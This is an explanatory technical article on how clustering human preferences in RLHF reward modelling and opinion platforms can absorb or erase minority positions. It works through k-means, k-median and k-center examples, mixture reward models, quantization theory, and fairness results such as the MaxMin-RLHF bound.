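# How clustering human preferences can erase minority values, and what fairness constraints can prevent

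## How many people's judgments become a few clusters

Preference clustering sorts people into a few groups by the judgments they make and uses one summary to represent everyone in each group. Developers of language models do this when they train a handful of scoring functions on feedback from thousands of raters. Online consultation platforms do it when they divide the participants in a debate into a few opinion groups. Some people's views always fit the summaries badly, and depending on how the sorting works, a group with unusual values can end up with no summary that resembles its position.

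### From comparisons to a reward model

Most of the raw material consists of preference comparisons: a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Suppose ten people compare a formal and a casual draft of the same email. Seven choose the formal draft and three the casual one. A developer who wants to train on these choices first needs a reward model, a learned function $r$ that scores answers so that preferred ones score higher. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step:

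$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}} = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $P(y \succ y')$ is the probability that a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$, and it depends only on the difference between their scores. Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$, averaged over all comparisons. For the ten email readers, the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of the score gap equals 0.7, so the formal draft scores higher by $\ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$. If they had split evenly, the gap would be zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses the same contrast between a formal and a casual answer to show how one shared reward can average two users' preferences and satisfy neither user.

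The gap of 0.85 fits two different populations. In one, each of the ten people picks the formal draft 70% of the time. In the other, seven people always pick it and three never do. Standard training assumes something like the first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that it treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy readings of a common truth.

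In Lambert's outline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects people's preferences and fits a reward model to them. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one stage of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers, where the reward doesn't depend on human preferences.

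The optimisation step can widen a disagreement that the reward model recorded faithfully. Developers usually penalise the model for drifting from its starting point $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and the ideal result under that penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\beta$ sets how hard the developer pushes. If the starting model writes formal and casual drafts equally often, $\beta = 1$ yields 70% formal drafts, the same as the raters' split. With $\beta = 5$ the figure is 98.6%. Three readers in ten wanted the casual draft, and the trained model almost never writes it.

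### Centres, k and three ways to measure a bad fit

One response is to allow a few scores instead of forcing everyone into one. Clustering algorithms treat each person as a point, which may stand for a list of votes, a set of ratings or a numerical encoding of a written profile. The algorithm chooses $k$ centres and assigns each person to the nearest one. The distance from person $i$ to the closest centre in the chosen set $X$ is $D_i(X)$. *Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) sets out the three classic objectives, which differ only in how they combine these distances. For example, suppose the seven formal readers are at 10 on a line, the three casual readers are at 0, and one centre can go anywhere between them.

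| Objective | Quantity to minimise | Best single centre |
|---|---|---|
| k-median | $\sum_i D_i(X)$ | 10 |
| k-means | $\sum_i D_i(X)^2$ | 7 |
| k-center | $\max_i D_i(X)$ | 5 |

With $k = 1$, the k-median centre sits at the majority's position. The k-means centre is the average of all positions, or centroid, so it lies closer to the majority without reaching it. The k-center objective depends only on the person farthest from the centre, so group size has no effect. With $k = 2$, all three objectives place one centre on each group, which removes the conflict. The conflict arises when a population holds more distinct positions than there are centres.

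### Fitting groups and rewards together

A centre can also be a reward function. "Distance" then means how badly that function predicts a person's comparisons. A mixture model makes the idea exact by supposing that the population contains $K$ hidden subpopulations, each with its own reward $r_k$, and that the observed choices blend them:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\, \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y')\big)$$

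*MiCRo* (2025) uses this form, with weights $w_k$ that change with the prompt.

Fitting such a model looks circular, since one needs the groups to fit the rewards and the rewards to find the groups. Expectation-maximisation (EM) breaks the circle by alternating between the two. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, write out the steps for PREC, a method that learns a few reward models for simulated robots from users' good-or-bad labels. In the E-step, the algorithm takes user $i$ and cluster $k$ and multiplies together the probabilities that reward $k$ gives to each of that user's labels. Call the product $L_{ik}$. The cluster's responsibility for the user is then

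$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k L_{ik}}{\sum_{j} \rho_j L_{ij}}$$

where $\rho_k$ is a prior weight for the cluster. PREC places each user in the cluster with the highest responsibility. In the M-step it refits every cluster's reward to its members' labels, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a "formal" cluster has a prior of 0.9 and a "casual" cluster has a prior of 0.1, and their rewards assign probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 to any casual choice. After a user who belongs in the casual cluster makes one casual choice, that cluster's responsibility for the user is 0.23, so the algorithm assigns the user to "formal". After three casual choices, the responsibility rises to 0.68 and the assignment changes to "casual". With equal priors, the responsibility would be 0.73 after one choice, enough to place the user correctly. A developer who sets priors to match group sizes therefore makes the algorithm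 require more evidence to place members of small groups correctly.

A second weakness of small clusters is that a reward fitted to very few users overfits, and the poor fit then disrupts the next round of assignments. Kim and colleagues address this with a "leaky" M-step, in which every user also counts in every other cluster with a small weight. This makes the small cluster's reward more stable but dilutes its members' influence on it. If ten members count fully and 990 outsiders count at 0.01 each, with equal numbers of labels per user, the outsiders supply about half of the total weight.

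### Where clusters enter

The most direct way to use clusters is to train one reward model for each. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) fits a separate simple reward to each inferred preference group, so that the size of one group does not affect another's reward. It attributes its improvements to this separation rather than to clustering itself. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) uses EM to find clusters and their rewards, then trains a single model to improve results for whichever cluster it currently serves worst.

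Other systems use clusters to supplement what they infer about each user. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe each user's preferences, runs k-means on encodings of the descriptions, and refines the resulting centroids into "user prototypes". A new user is assigned to the nearest prototype. The final score for an answer adds two averages, one over scores from the user's own inferred criteria and one over scores from similar users, so the two count equally. This reduces noise for users with close neighbours, but when a user's nearest prototype is far away, half the score reflects the tastes of people unlike them.

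On consultation platforms such as Polis, the clusters are groups of participants who voted similarly on one another's statements. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, work on a related problem with rankings. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with $n$ people's rankings of the same options and looks for $k$ rankings that represent those people, as a committee with $k$ seats might. Unlike in clustering, no person belongs to a particular output ranking. The output rankings also carry equal weight and may repeat, whereas clusters vary in size.

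### Why developers compress

A separate reward model for each person would avoid all this, but each person provides too little data to train one. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five prompt-response pairs. Five ratings are not enough to determine a person's values on every topic a chatbot may be asked about. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) therefore presents clustering as a compromise between a single reward model for everyone and a separate one for each person.

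People are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of feedback on chatbots from people in 75 countries, and found 44 cases where one person scored the same answer from the same model, to the same prompt, 15 to 90 points apart on different occasions. The search covered only large gaps, so it gives no error rate, but it shows that a single score can be badly misleading.

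Kim and colleagues also point to the work of checking each controller. US regulators require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for medical powered exoskeletons, and a separately learned controller for every wearer would multiply that work. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) favour a small set on normative grounds, because extreme personalisation may reinforce people's biases and enclose them in echo chambers.

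These are good reasons to pool people's judgments, but they don't determine who should be grouped together. Pooling reduces noise only among people who agree. When a dissenter is placed in a majority cluster, more labels from the other members make the reward a more precise estimate of the majority's preferences, which are wrong for the dissenter.

### Five ways a position can disappear

Data cleaning removes some positions before clustering starts, because its filters treat dissent as carelessness. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common spam filters on two datasets with known spammers, one of 123 people rating harmful language and one of 207 crowdworkers answering questions about their work. The filters often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. Removing fewer than 5% of raters worked best, and beyond that the average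 answer moved further from the genuine raters' average. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer, so filters that look for erratic raters are looking for the wrong pattern.

Cleaning can also remove the contested items themselves. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for several media, dropped 15% of its samples because annotators reached no consensus. Each sample came with a written criterion, which makes disagreement look more like error. The same rule would discard far more data on contested values. Ali and colleagues found differing ratings on 85.3% of their prompt-response pairs, although that figure counts even a 4 against a 5 on their five-point scale as a difference.

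A minority position can remain in the data after cleaning and still go undetected. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method for separating real disagreement from spam. In simulations it recovered most of a minority's true labels from a quarter as much data as the majority had, but less accurately than the majority's labels. Some items may also have too few minority raters to distinguish dissent from spam. Detection is harder in datasets without rater identities, because the same vote shares can come from many different populations. If ten people split 7–3 on two questions, the same three may have dissented both times, which would suggest a group, or six people may have dissented once each.

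Absorption happens during clustering. The group gets no centre of its own, and the algorithm assigns its members to a centre set mainly by other people. This can happen even when the group is clearly visible in the data.

A group can be outvoted inside any mixed cluster, even when there is only one cluster and no sorting. *PAFO* (2026) observes that a reward model trained on everyone's data tends to learn the majority's preferences, and therefore trains the model further on minority data. While an absorbed group needs another centre, an outvoted group may also gain from a different way of combining judgments within the cluster. In the email example, changing the objective moved the single centre from 10 to 5.

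A procedure that keeps only the most popular answer can discard others that most people accept. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts, picking the most accepted answer discarded another that at least two of the three people had accepted. Answers in the third position won on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73. The study measures only what the counting rule discards. The panels were tiny and nobody trained a reward model on the results, so it doesn't show how a finished chatbot would behave.

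Finally, a developer can model a position and then ignore it at deployment. Suppose a set of reward models includes one for a minority, with 5% of the weight. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues describe three ways to use such a set. The system can show every model's answer, including the minority's, or merge the answers into one. It can let a user's stated preference select a model, so that anyone who asks for the minority's answer gets it. Or it can sample models in proportion to their weights, so that the minority's answer appears in about one reply in twenty. If the developer always uses the model with the most weight, the minority's answer never appears. Reweighting can fix this, but Wu and Bodhwani (2026) note in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that no weighting can restore a perspective absent from the set.

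### Size, distance and internal agreement

A group can fail to get its own cluster even when it is as large as every other group. Chen and colleagues give an example with three centres to place and three groups, A, B and C, that each hold a third of the people. A is widely spread and very far from the others, while B and C are each tight and lie close together. The best k-means or k-median solution puts two centres in A and makes B and C share the third. Sharing adds little error because B and C are so close, while a second centre in A removes a lot because A's members disagree so much with one another.

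Size, distance from others and internal agreement therefore don't always go together, and a method may assume one of them instead of measuring it. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) gives everyone in a cluster the same preference vector, though it acknowledges that real members would be similar, not identical. Members of demographic groups agree much less than this. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within groups using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. A single centre for either group would represent many of its members badly. Clusters built from judgments may be tighter, but Wu and Bodhwani caution that a component that predicts people's choices well need not correspond to any real community.

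## Which groups lose their own centre when distances are minimised

When a population holds more positions than there are centres, some groups have to share a centre. If every group is tight and there is one centre too few, the best k-means solution merges the two groups that add the least squared error when combined. An exact formula gives this increase in error.

### What it costs to merge two groups

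Let one group hold a share $a$ of the population and another a share $b$, with a distance $D$ between their averages. The best single centre for both is their joint average, which lies $\frac{b}{a+b}D$ from the first group's average and $\frac{a}{a+b}D$ from the second's. Moving a centre a distance $c$ away from a group's average adds $c^2$ per member, however spread out the group is. The merger therefore adds

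$$a\left(\frac{bD}{a+b}\right)^2 + b\left(\frac{aD}{a+b}\right)^2 = \frac{ab}{a+b}\,D^2$$

Großwendt, Röglin and Schmidt (2019), in *Analysis of Ward's Method*, state this formula and show that merging two groups always raises the clustering objective by between half of $\min(a,b)\,D^2$ and the whole of it. Absorbing a small group therefore raises the objective by roughly the group's share times the squared distance. The size of the group it joins hardly matters. At $D=1$, merging a 2% group with a 49% group adds 0.019, while merging it with a 20% group adds 0.018. A group half as large has to be about 1.4 times as far away to add the same amount.

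### Two camps and a minority

Suppose two equal majority camps are at $(-s,0)$ and $(s,0)$, a minority with share $p$ is at $(0,h)$, and only two centres are allowed. The horizontal axis is the main dispute, on which the minority is in the middle. The vertical axis is an issue on which the minority disagrees with both camps. We assume for now that all members of a group hold the same position.

The two camps each hold $(1-p)/2$ of the people and are $2s$ apart, so merging them costs $(1-p)s^2$. Merging the minority with either camp costs $\frac{p(1-p)}{1+p}(s^2+h^2)$. The second option is cheaper, and k-means absorbs the minority, when

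$$h < \frac{s}{\sqrt{p}}$$

A 10% group needs to be more than $3.16s$ away from the main axis to get its own centre, and a 2% group more than $7.07s$.

With $s=1$, $h=3$ and $p=0.1$, the mean squared distance is 0.82 if the minority shares a centre with one camp and 0.90 if the two camps share one, so minimising it leaves the minority without its own centre. The shared centre lands near $(0.82, 0.55)$, which is 2.59 from the minority and 0.57 from the camp it joins. The other camp has a centre exactly at its own position. If the camps had shared a centre instead, every majority member would have been 1 away from it, and the minority would have had a centre at its own position. Lowering the mean squared distance by 0.08 therefore increases the minority's distance from its centre from 0 to 2.59.

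Suppose a platform codes agreement as 1, a pass as 0 and disagreement as −1, and the two camps vote in opposite ways on ten statements. The minority passes on those ten and disagrees with both camps on $L$ others. Then $s^2=10$ and $h^2=4L$, and a 10% minority gets a centre only if $L$ exceeds 25. A 2% minority would need more than 125 such statements. The threshold also depends on how often the main dispute appears in the questionnaire. If the organisers add ten more statements that divide the same two camps, the 10% minority needs more than 50 such statements instead of 25, although nobody's views have changed.

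### The same minority under k-median and k-center

For k-median, the best shared centre for two groups of unequal size is at the larger one, so merging them increases the objective by the smaller group's share times the unsquared distance between them. Merging the two camps increases it by $(1-p)s$, and merging the minority into a camp increases it by $p\sqrt{s^2+h^2}$, provided the minority is smaller than each camp. For k-center, only the largest distance from any group to its centre counts. This distance is $s$ if the camps share a centre and $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{s^2+h^2}$ if the minority shares one with a camp.

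| Objective | The minority gets a centre when $h$ exceeds | 10% minority | 2% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | $s/\sqrt{p}$ | $3.16s$ | $7.07s$ |
| k-median | $s\sqrt{1-2p}\,/\,p$ | $8.94s$ | $48.99s$ |
| k-center | $\sqrt{3}\,s$ | $1.73s$ | $1.73s$ |

Analysts often choose medians because outliers barely move them, but in this example that robustness works against the minority. At $h=3$ the k-median centre stays on the camp, 3.16 from the minority, whose members have no influence on its position. A k-center solution has the opposite defect, because one person at $(0,2s)$ would get a centre and the two camps would have to share the other, even if each held a million people.

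### Losing the axis before clustering starts

Some systems first reduce the data to fewer dimensions, for example with principal component analysis (PCA). Applied to opinion data, PCA chooses the subspace that minimises the sum of squared distances between people and their projections (Grossi, 2026, *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*). This keeps the directions along which people vary most.

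In the three-camp example, the variance is $(1-p)s^2$ along the horizontal axis and $p(1-p)h^2$ along the vertical axis. PCA with one component drops the vertical axis when $h < s/\sqrt{p}$, the same threshold as for k-means. With $s=1$, $h=3$ and $p=0.1$, the variances are 0.90 and 0.81, so PCA drops the issue that defines the minority. The thresholds match exactly because the example is symmetric. With unequal camps, the first component tilts and keeps a little of the minority's axis.

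After the projection, the minority sits at zero, halfway between the camps, and looks like a group of moderates. Adding a third centre would separate it from the camps but group it with any real moderates, people who pass on the main dispute and agree with the majority on everything else. Keeping a second component solves the problem here. But in data with hundreds of statements, there are many other sources of disagreement and the analyst keeps only a few components (Polis keeps two), so the minority's axis may be dropped. Grossi doubts that either objective suits democratic deliberation as it stands, since PCA doesn't guarantee fair representation and k-means can leave people in a cluster whose centroid is far from them.

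### When a spread-out group takes the centres

In the examples so far, the minority loses its own centre because it is small. But centres don't always go where people are concentrated. In an example from Chen and colleagues with three groups of equal size, the wide, remote group gets two of the three centres, and the two tight groups share the third.

The merging formula shows how close the two tight groups must be to end up sharing a centre. Sharing raises the mean squared distance by $d^2/6$, where $d$ is the distance between them. Giving the wide group a second centre lowers it by $c^2/3$, where $c$ is the distance from the middle of the group to the middle of each half. If the wide group fills a disc of radius $R$ evenly, $c$ is about $0.42R$, so the tight groups share a centre whenever they are closer than $0.6R$. Chen and colleagues imagine the points as homes and the centres as public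 parks. The suburb gets two parks, and two dense urban areas share one.

The most extreme case that Chen and colleagues give has six people and three centres. Two people are at one point, two are at another point one unit away, and the last two are each infinitely far from everyone else. All three objectives give each of the last two their own centre and leave the other four people to share the third. Chen and colleagues use such cases to argue for a rule that entitles every sufficiently large group to a centre.

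Disagreement inside the majority can also deprive a minority of its own centre. In the example of two camps with $s=1$ and a 2% minority at $h=3$, each camp could be split into equal halves at $+t$ and $-t$ on a third issue. With $k=3$, the minority gets the third centre only if $t$ is below about 0.63. If $t$ is between that value and 1, dividing one of the camps reduces the total squared distance more, and with $k=4$ the same is true of dividing the other camp. The minority then gets its own centre only when $k=5$, even though it is at least three times as far from the camps as the halves of a camp are from their own average. A 10% minority in the same place would get the third centre.

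Whether a group gets its own centre therefore depends on its share times its squared distance from the nearest other centre, compared with how much the same centre could reduce the total squared distance elsewhere. The number $k$ sets how many centres are available. If k-means finds no cluster for a minority, a developer can't tell from this alone whether the minority is small, close to a majority camp, or competing with a majority that is divided over something else.

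Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006), in *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, found in experiments on ordinary data that k-means tends to produce clusters of relatively uniform size whatever the true sizes are. The coefficient of variation of the cluster sizes, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean, was typically between 0.3 and 1.0. A population with one group of 80% and four of 5% has a coefficient of 1.5, so k-means would tend to split the large group and combine some of the small ones. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) calls this the "uniform effect". Letting each point belong partly to several clusters, as fuzzy k-means does, is not an obvious fix, because the paper notes reports that the effect is stronger there.

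Using more clusters can help. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) shows a two-dimensional dataset with three groups of unequal size that k-means fails to recover with three clusters. With six, the clusters are purer, and a second step can merge those that belong together. The result then depends heavily on the merging rule. Ward's method, a standard one, repeatedly merges the pair of clusters for which the formula above gives the smallest value, so it discounts small groups in the same way. Großwendt and colleagues prove that Ward's method finds the best k-means clustering if the centres are far enough apart, and the distance required for this guarantee grows with the imbalance. It is 4.8 times the largest cluster radius for equal groups, 8 times for groups of 45%, 45% and 10%, and 16 times for groups of 49%, 49% and 2%. These distances are sufficient but not necessary,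 so Ward's method may also succeed at shorter ones.

### Where the centres go when there are many

With many centres, one can ask about regions instead of groups. Engineers studied this problem for signal compression, where the centres are the limited set of values a device can transmit. Gersho (1979), in *Asymptotically Optimal Block Quantization*, gave a heuristic argument for signals with several dimensions. According to *Asymptotic optimality of scalar Gersho quantizers*, the argument's central idea is that in an optimal solution with many centres, each centre's cell contributes about equally to the total error. Otherwise, moving a centre from a cell with little error to one with a lot would reduce the total.

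The placement law follows in three steps. Let $f$ be the density of people and $g$ the density of centres in a small region of $d$-dimensional space.

1. Each centre serves a number of people proportional to $f/g$.
2. Those people are at a typical distance proportional to $g^{-1/d}$ from it.
3. If the objective adds up distances raised to the power $m$, each cell contributes about $\frac{f}{g}\,g^{-m/d}$.

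Setting this contribution equal everywhere gives

$$g \propto f^{\,d/(d+m)}$$

with $m=1$ for k-median and $m=2$ for k-means. The exponent is below 1, so the density of centres rises more slowly than the density of people. Quattrocchi (2024), in *Asymptotics for Optimal Empirical Quantization of Measures*, reaches the same exponent by minimising the total error over all possible densities of centres.

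For example, suppose two regions of the same area hold 90% and 10% of a population. In the plane, the k-means exponent is $1/2$, so a ninefold difference in people becomes a threefold difference in centres, and the sparse region gets 25% of them. The k-median exponent is $2/3$, which gives the sparse region 19%. Under k-means, the sparse region's residents are still 1.7 times as far from their nearest centre as the others. If centres followed headcount exactly, they would be three times as far away, and their region's share of centres would fall from 25% to 10%. According to Quattrocchi's heuristic argument, this is roughly what happens if every centre must represent the same number of people, so a rule that may sound fair would leave the sparse region worse served.

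Gastner and Newman, in *Optimal design of spatial distribution networks*, tested the k-median version on real geography. Based on 2000 census data, they used an optimisation program to place 5,000 facilities in the lower 48 United States to minimise the average distance from people's homes. On a logarithmic plot of facility density against population density, the slope was 0.663, against a predicted 0.667. Using the same cell areas to calculate both densities could have produced a positive slope artificially, so they ran a second test with distorted maps, which confirmed the exponent. They explain that facility density rises more slowly than population density because, in a crowded area, the second-nearest facility is hardly farther away than the nearest, so removing one adds little to the average distance.

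Zador's theorem, which gives the rate at which the smallest possible error falls as centres are added, goes back to Zador's doctoral thesis in the 1960s. Boutoille and Pagès (2026), in *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences*, recount that Bucklew and Wise later extended it with a gap in the proof, and that Graf and Luschgy gave the first fully rigorous proof in 2000. Graf and Luschgy also have a companion result on where the centres lie. Sagna (2007), in *Universal L^s-rate-optimality of L^r-optimal quantizers by dilatation and contraction*, states that the distribution of centres in near-optimal solutions approaches a density proportional to $f^{d/(d+m)}$ as the number of centres grows, provided the population has a smooth density without very heavy tails.

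These conditions restrict what the law implies for preference data. The law describes the limit as $k$ grows large, but opinion platforms and reward-model developers often use only a handful of clusters. The group-by-group comparisons above are a better guide in those cases. The advantage for sparse regions also shrinks as dimensions are added, because the k-means exponent $d/(d+2)$ approaches 1. With ten dimensions, the sparse region in the example would get 14% of the centres instead of 25%, and Zador's theorem implies that halving the typical distance would take about a thousand times as many centres.

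When the centres are reward functions, misfit is usually measured by log-loss rather than squared distance. The avoidable part of that loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a person's true choice probabilities and the predicted ones. Boutoille and Pagès extend Zador's theorem to a family of measures that includes both this divergence and squared distance, and in their version the local shape of the measure affects how much each region counts. If a person picks an answer 50% of the time and the model predicts 55%, the avoidable loss is 0.005, but if the true figure is 90% and the model predicts 95%, the loss is 0.021. The same five-point gap produces about four times the loss where preferences are firm, so a minority with firm preferences is somewhat harder to absorb than its distance in percentage points suggests.

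### When the software doesn't find the best solution

So far, this section has considered the best possible clustering, which is computationally hard to find in general. Most software uses Lloyd's algorithm, which assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats until nothing changes. It can stop at a local optimum, a solution that small changes can't improve even though a better one exists.

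Minimising distances can leave a group without its own centre even if the group is neither small nor close to another. In *Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means*, Qian, Zhang and Chen (2020) consider three equal groups on a line, each spread evenly over a short interval centred at −2, 0 or 2. With $k=3$, the best solution gives each group a centre. But placing two centres in the first group and one at 1, midway between the other two groups, is also a local optimum if the intervals extend less than 0.4 either side of their midpoints. If they extend 0.3, the error is about 23 times that of the best solution. Qian and colleagues prove that for well-separated groups of equal size, essentially every bad local optimum has this form, with several centres on one group and one centre between several others. Which groups share a centre depends on where the algorithm started.

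In the three-camp example with $s=1$ and a 10% minority, suppose Lloyd's algorithm starts with one centre on each of the two larger camps. The minority joins one of these centres and stays with it until $h$ reaches about 10.95. So when $h$ is between 3.16 and 10.95, the best solution gives the minority its own centre, but the algorithm never finds that solution from this start.

The standard remedy is k-means++, which picks the first starting centre at random from the data and each later one with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. This makes remote groups more likely to receive a starting centre. At $h=4$, where the optimal k-means solution gives the minority its own centre, k-means++ places a starting centre in the minority in 54% of runs, and Lloyd's algorithm then keeps it there. Analysts usually repeat the procedure and keep the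 run with the lowest error, and with ten runs they would almost always find the optimal solution.

At $h=3$, however, repeating the clustering hurts the minority. About 42% of single runs start a centre on the minority and keep it there, although merging the minority into another cluster would give a slightly lower error. An analyst who does ten runs and keeps the one with the lowest error will almost certainly discard those solutions. Better optimisation therefore protects only groups above the threshold, because groups below it keep their own centre only when a run misses the lowest error.

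Software can also delete a minority's centre after finding it. *Small Is Not Dead* (Weiss, 2026) examines e-means, a fast k-means variant in FAISS, a library for searching and clustering large collections of numerical encodings. At regular intervals, e-means removes every cluster with less than a tenth of the average number of points and uses its centre to split a large cluster. With $k=5$, a group with less than 2% of the data can lose its centre, however far it is from everyone else. On most encodings the rule is useful because the small clusters are redundant. But Weiss built a dataset with 20 large groups of 2,000 points and three remote groups of 80, and set $k=23$. In all ten runs, k-means++ placed a centre on each remote group, but e-means had removed all three by the end.

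These removals increased the error that the algorithm is supposed to minimise. On a forestry dataset with some rare soil types, e-means ended with an error 58% higher than that of 25 rounds of Lloyd's algorithm, but 24% lower when the removal rule was switched off. Weiss's fix is to remove a small cluster only if its centre is also close to another centre, with an exception for centres that have received no points for a long time. On the artificial dataset, this fix kept all three remote groups in every run and did not measurably increase running time. Before Weiss proposed it, the library's maintainers had switched the rule off by default for data with one or two dimensions, but not for higher-dimensional data, such as most encodings of people's written preferences.

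## Proofs that a single reward favours the larger group

Standard RLHF is the case $k=1$, where everyone shares one centre, a single reward function. *MaxMin-RLHF* proves that a single reward function must fail some groups. The proof first shows that training on pooled comparisons averages the groups' choice probabilities, and then converts a group's distance from that average into a loss for the group.

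### The average that one reward fits

Let group $u$ supply a share $w_u$ of all comparisons. For a prompt and two answers $y$ and $y'$, let $p_u$ be the probability that a random member of group $u$ prefers $y$. The paper defines the diversity between groups $i$ and $j$ as the total variation distance between their preference distributions. For a single comparison, this distance is $|p_i - p_j|$.

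Pooled training ignores which group a comparison came from, so the fitted reward reproduces the overall frequency of each choice:

$$p^* = \sum_u w_u\, p_u$$

Suppose 70% of comparisons come from people who choose the formal draft of an email 90% of the time, and 30% from people who choose it 20% of the time. The fitted probability is 0.69, which is 0.21 away from the majority and 0.49 away from the minority. With two groups, group $u$'s distance from the fitted probability is always $(1-w_u)$ times the diversity, so the smaller group is further away.

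Fitting a single reward averages the two groups' preference probabilities, not their rewards. The groups' reward gaps between the drafts are 2.20 and −1.39. Their weighted mean is 1.12, but the fitted gap is $\ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.80$. Strong preferences therefore count for less than they would if the developer averaged the rewards.

### From a wrong average to a loss

With more than two groups, the proof picks a reference group $j$ and applies the triangle inequality. Group $u$'s distance from the average is at least its distance from $j$ minus $j$'s distance from the average. The second of these is at most the weighted mean of $j$'s distances from all the groups. Together they give

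$$|p_u - p^*| \;\ge\; (1-w_u)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = |p_u - p_j| - \max_{k\neq u}|p_k - p_j|$$

Here $\epsilon$ is how much further $u$ is from $j$ than any other group is.

The next step assumes a linear reward, $r(x,y) = \langle \phi, \psi(x,y)\rangle$, where $\psi$ is a fixed list of numerical features of the prompt and answer, and $\phi$ is the list of weights to learn. If no feature vector is longer than $D$, changing the weights changes a choice probability by at most $4D$ times as much. The weights $\phi^*$ fitted to everyone therefore differ from the weights $\phi_u$ that fit group $u$ alone:

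$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-w_u)}{4D}$$

If the formal draft in the email example has a single feature of ½ and the casual draft has −½, the weight equals the score gap and $D=½$. The lower bound for the minority is then 0.245, and the true mismatch is 2.19. Most of the difference comes from the constant. The slope of $\sigma$ never exceeds ¼, so $D/2$ could replace $4D$, which would raise the bound to 1.96.

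The last step measures the damage after the language model has trained on the reward. Let $F_u(\pi)$ be group $u$'s average reward from model $\pi$, minus $\tau$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of $\pi$ from the starting model. The penalty $\tau$ is the inverse of the strength $\beta$ used earlier. The alignment gap is $F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi_{\text{pool}})$, where $\pi_u$ is the best model for the group alone and $\pi_{\text{pool}}$ is the one trained on the pooled reward. The published bound is

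$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\tau^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-w_u)}{D^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix multiplied by its own transpose, and $1/L$ is the smallest probability that the model gives to any answer.

This formula shouldn't be used for numerical estimates. The line before it contains the square of the mismatch, so the final factor should be $\epsilon^2(1-w_u)^2$, which is smaller, and an earlier line omits the normalising constants of the trained models. The qualitative conclusion survives, because substituting the formula for the ideal trained model into $F_u$ gives the gap exactly:

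$$\text{gap} = \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pool}}\,\|\,\pi_u)$$

This is positive whenever the two models differ.

The assumptions that matter most are that $\epsilon$ is positive and that some single reward can reproduce the averaged probabilities. With unlimited data there is no sampling error, so the theorem describes a loss that more data of the same kind can't remove. Linearity and bounded features mainly determine the constants. *MiCRo* drops linearity and proves that any single reward, however flexible, has a log-loss at least $2\rho K\,\mathrm{Var}(p_1,\dots,p_K)$ above the noise that would remain if the model were given each rater's group. Here $K$ is the number of groups and $\rho$ is the smallest share that any group has on any prompt. For the email readers, the bound is 0.15 and the true excess is 0.24. This bound averages each group's probabilities over answer pairs before taking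 the variance, so disagreements in opposite directions on different pairs can cancel out.

### Distant groups and mixed clusters

In the proof, "minority" means the group whose preferences are furthest from the average, which need not be the smallest group. Suppose 49% of people choose an answer 90% of the time, another 49% choose it 10% of the time, and the remaining 2% choose it half the time. The pooled probability is exactly 0.5, so a single reward fitted to it matches the smallest group exactly and is off by 0.4 for each of the large ones. A small group is at risk only if its preferences differ from the average, and a large group can be at risk too.

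The same argument applies inside any cluster with mixed membership, with $w_u$ meaning the group's share of that cluster, so the theorem does not show that clustering repairs the loss. Suppose two camps each make up 45% of the population and a minority makes up 10%. On the main dispute, the first camp chooses the first answer 90% of the time, the second camp 10%, and the minority 50%. On a second issue, both camps choose the first answer 90% of the time and the minority 10%. Now suppose the population is split into two clusters, with the whole minority placed in the first camp's cluster.

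| Issue | Minority's distance from a single reward | Minority's distance from its cluster's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Main dispute | 0 | 0.33 |
| Second issue | 0.72 | 0.65 |

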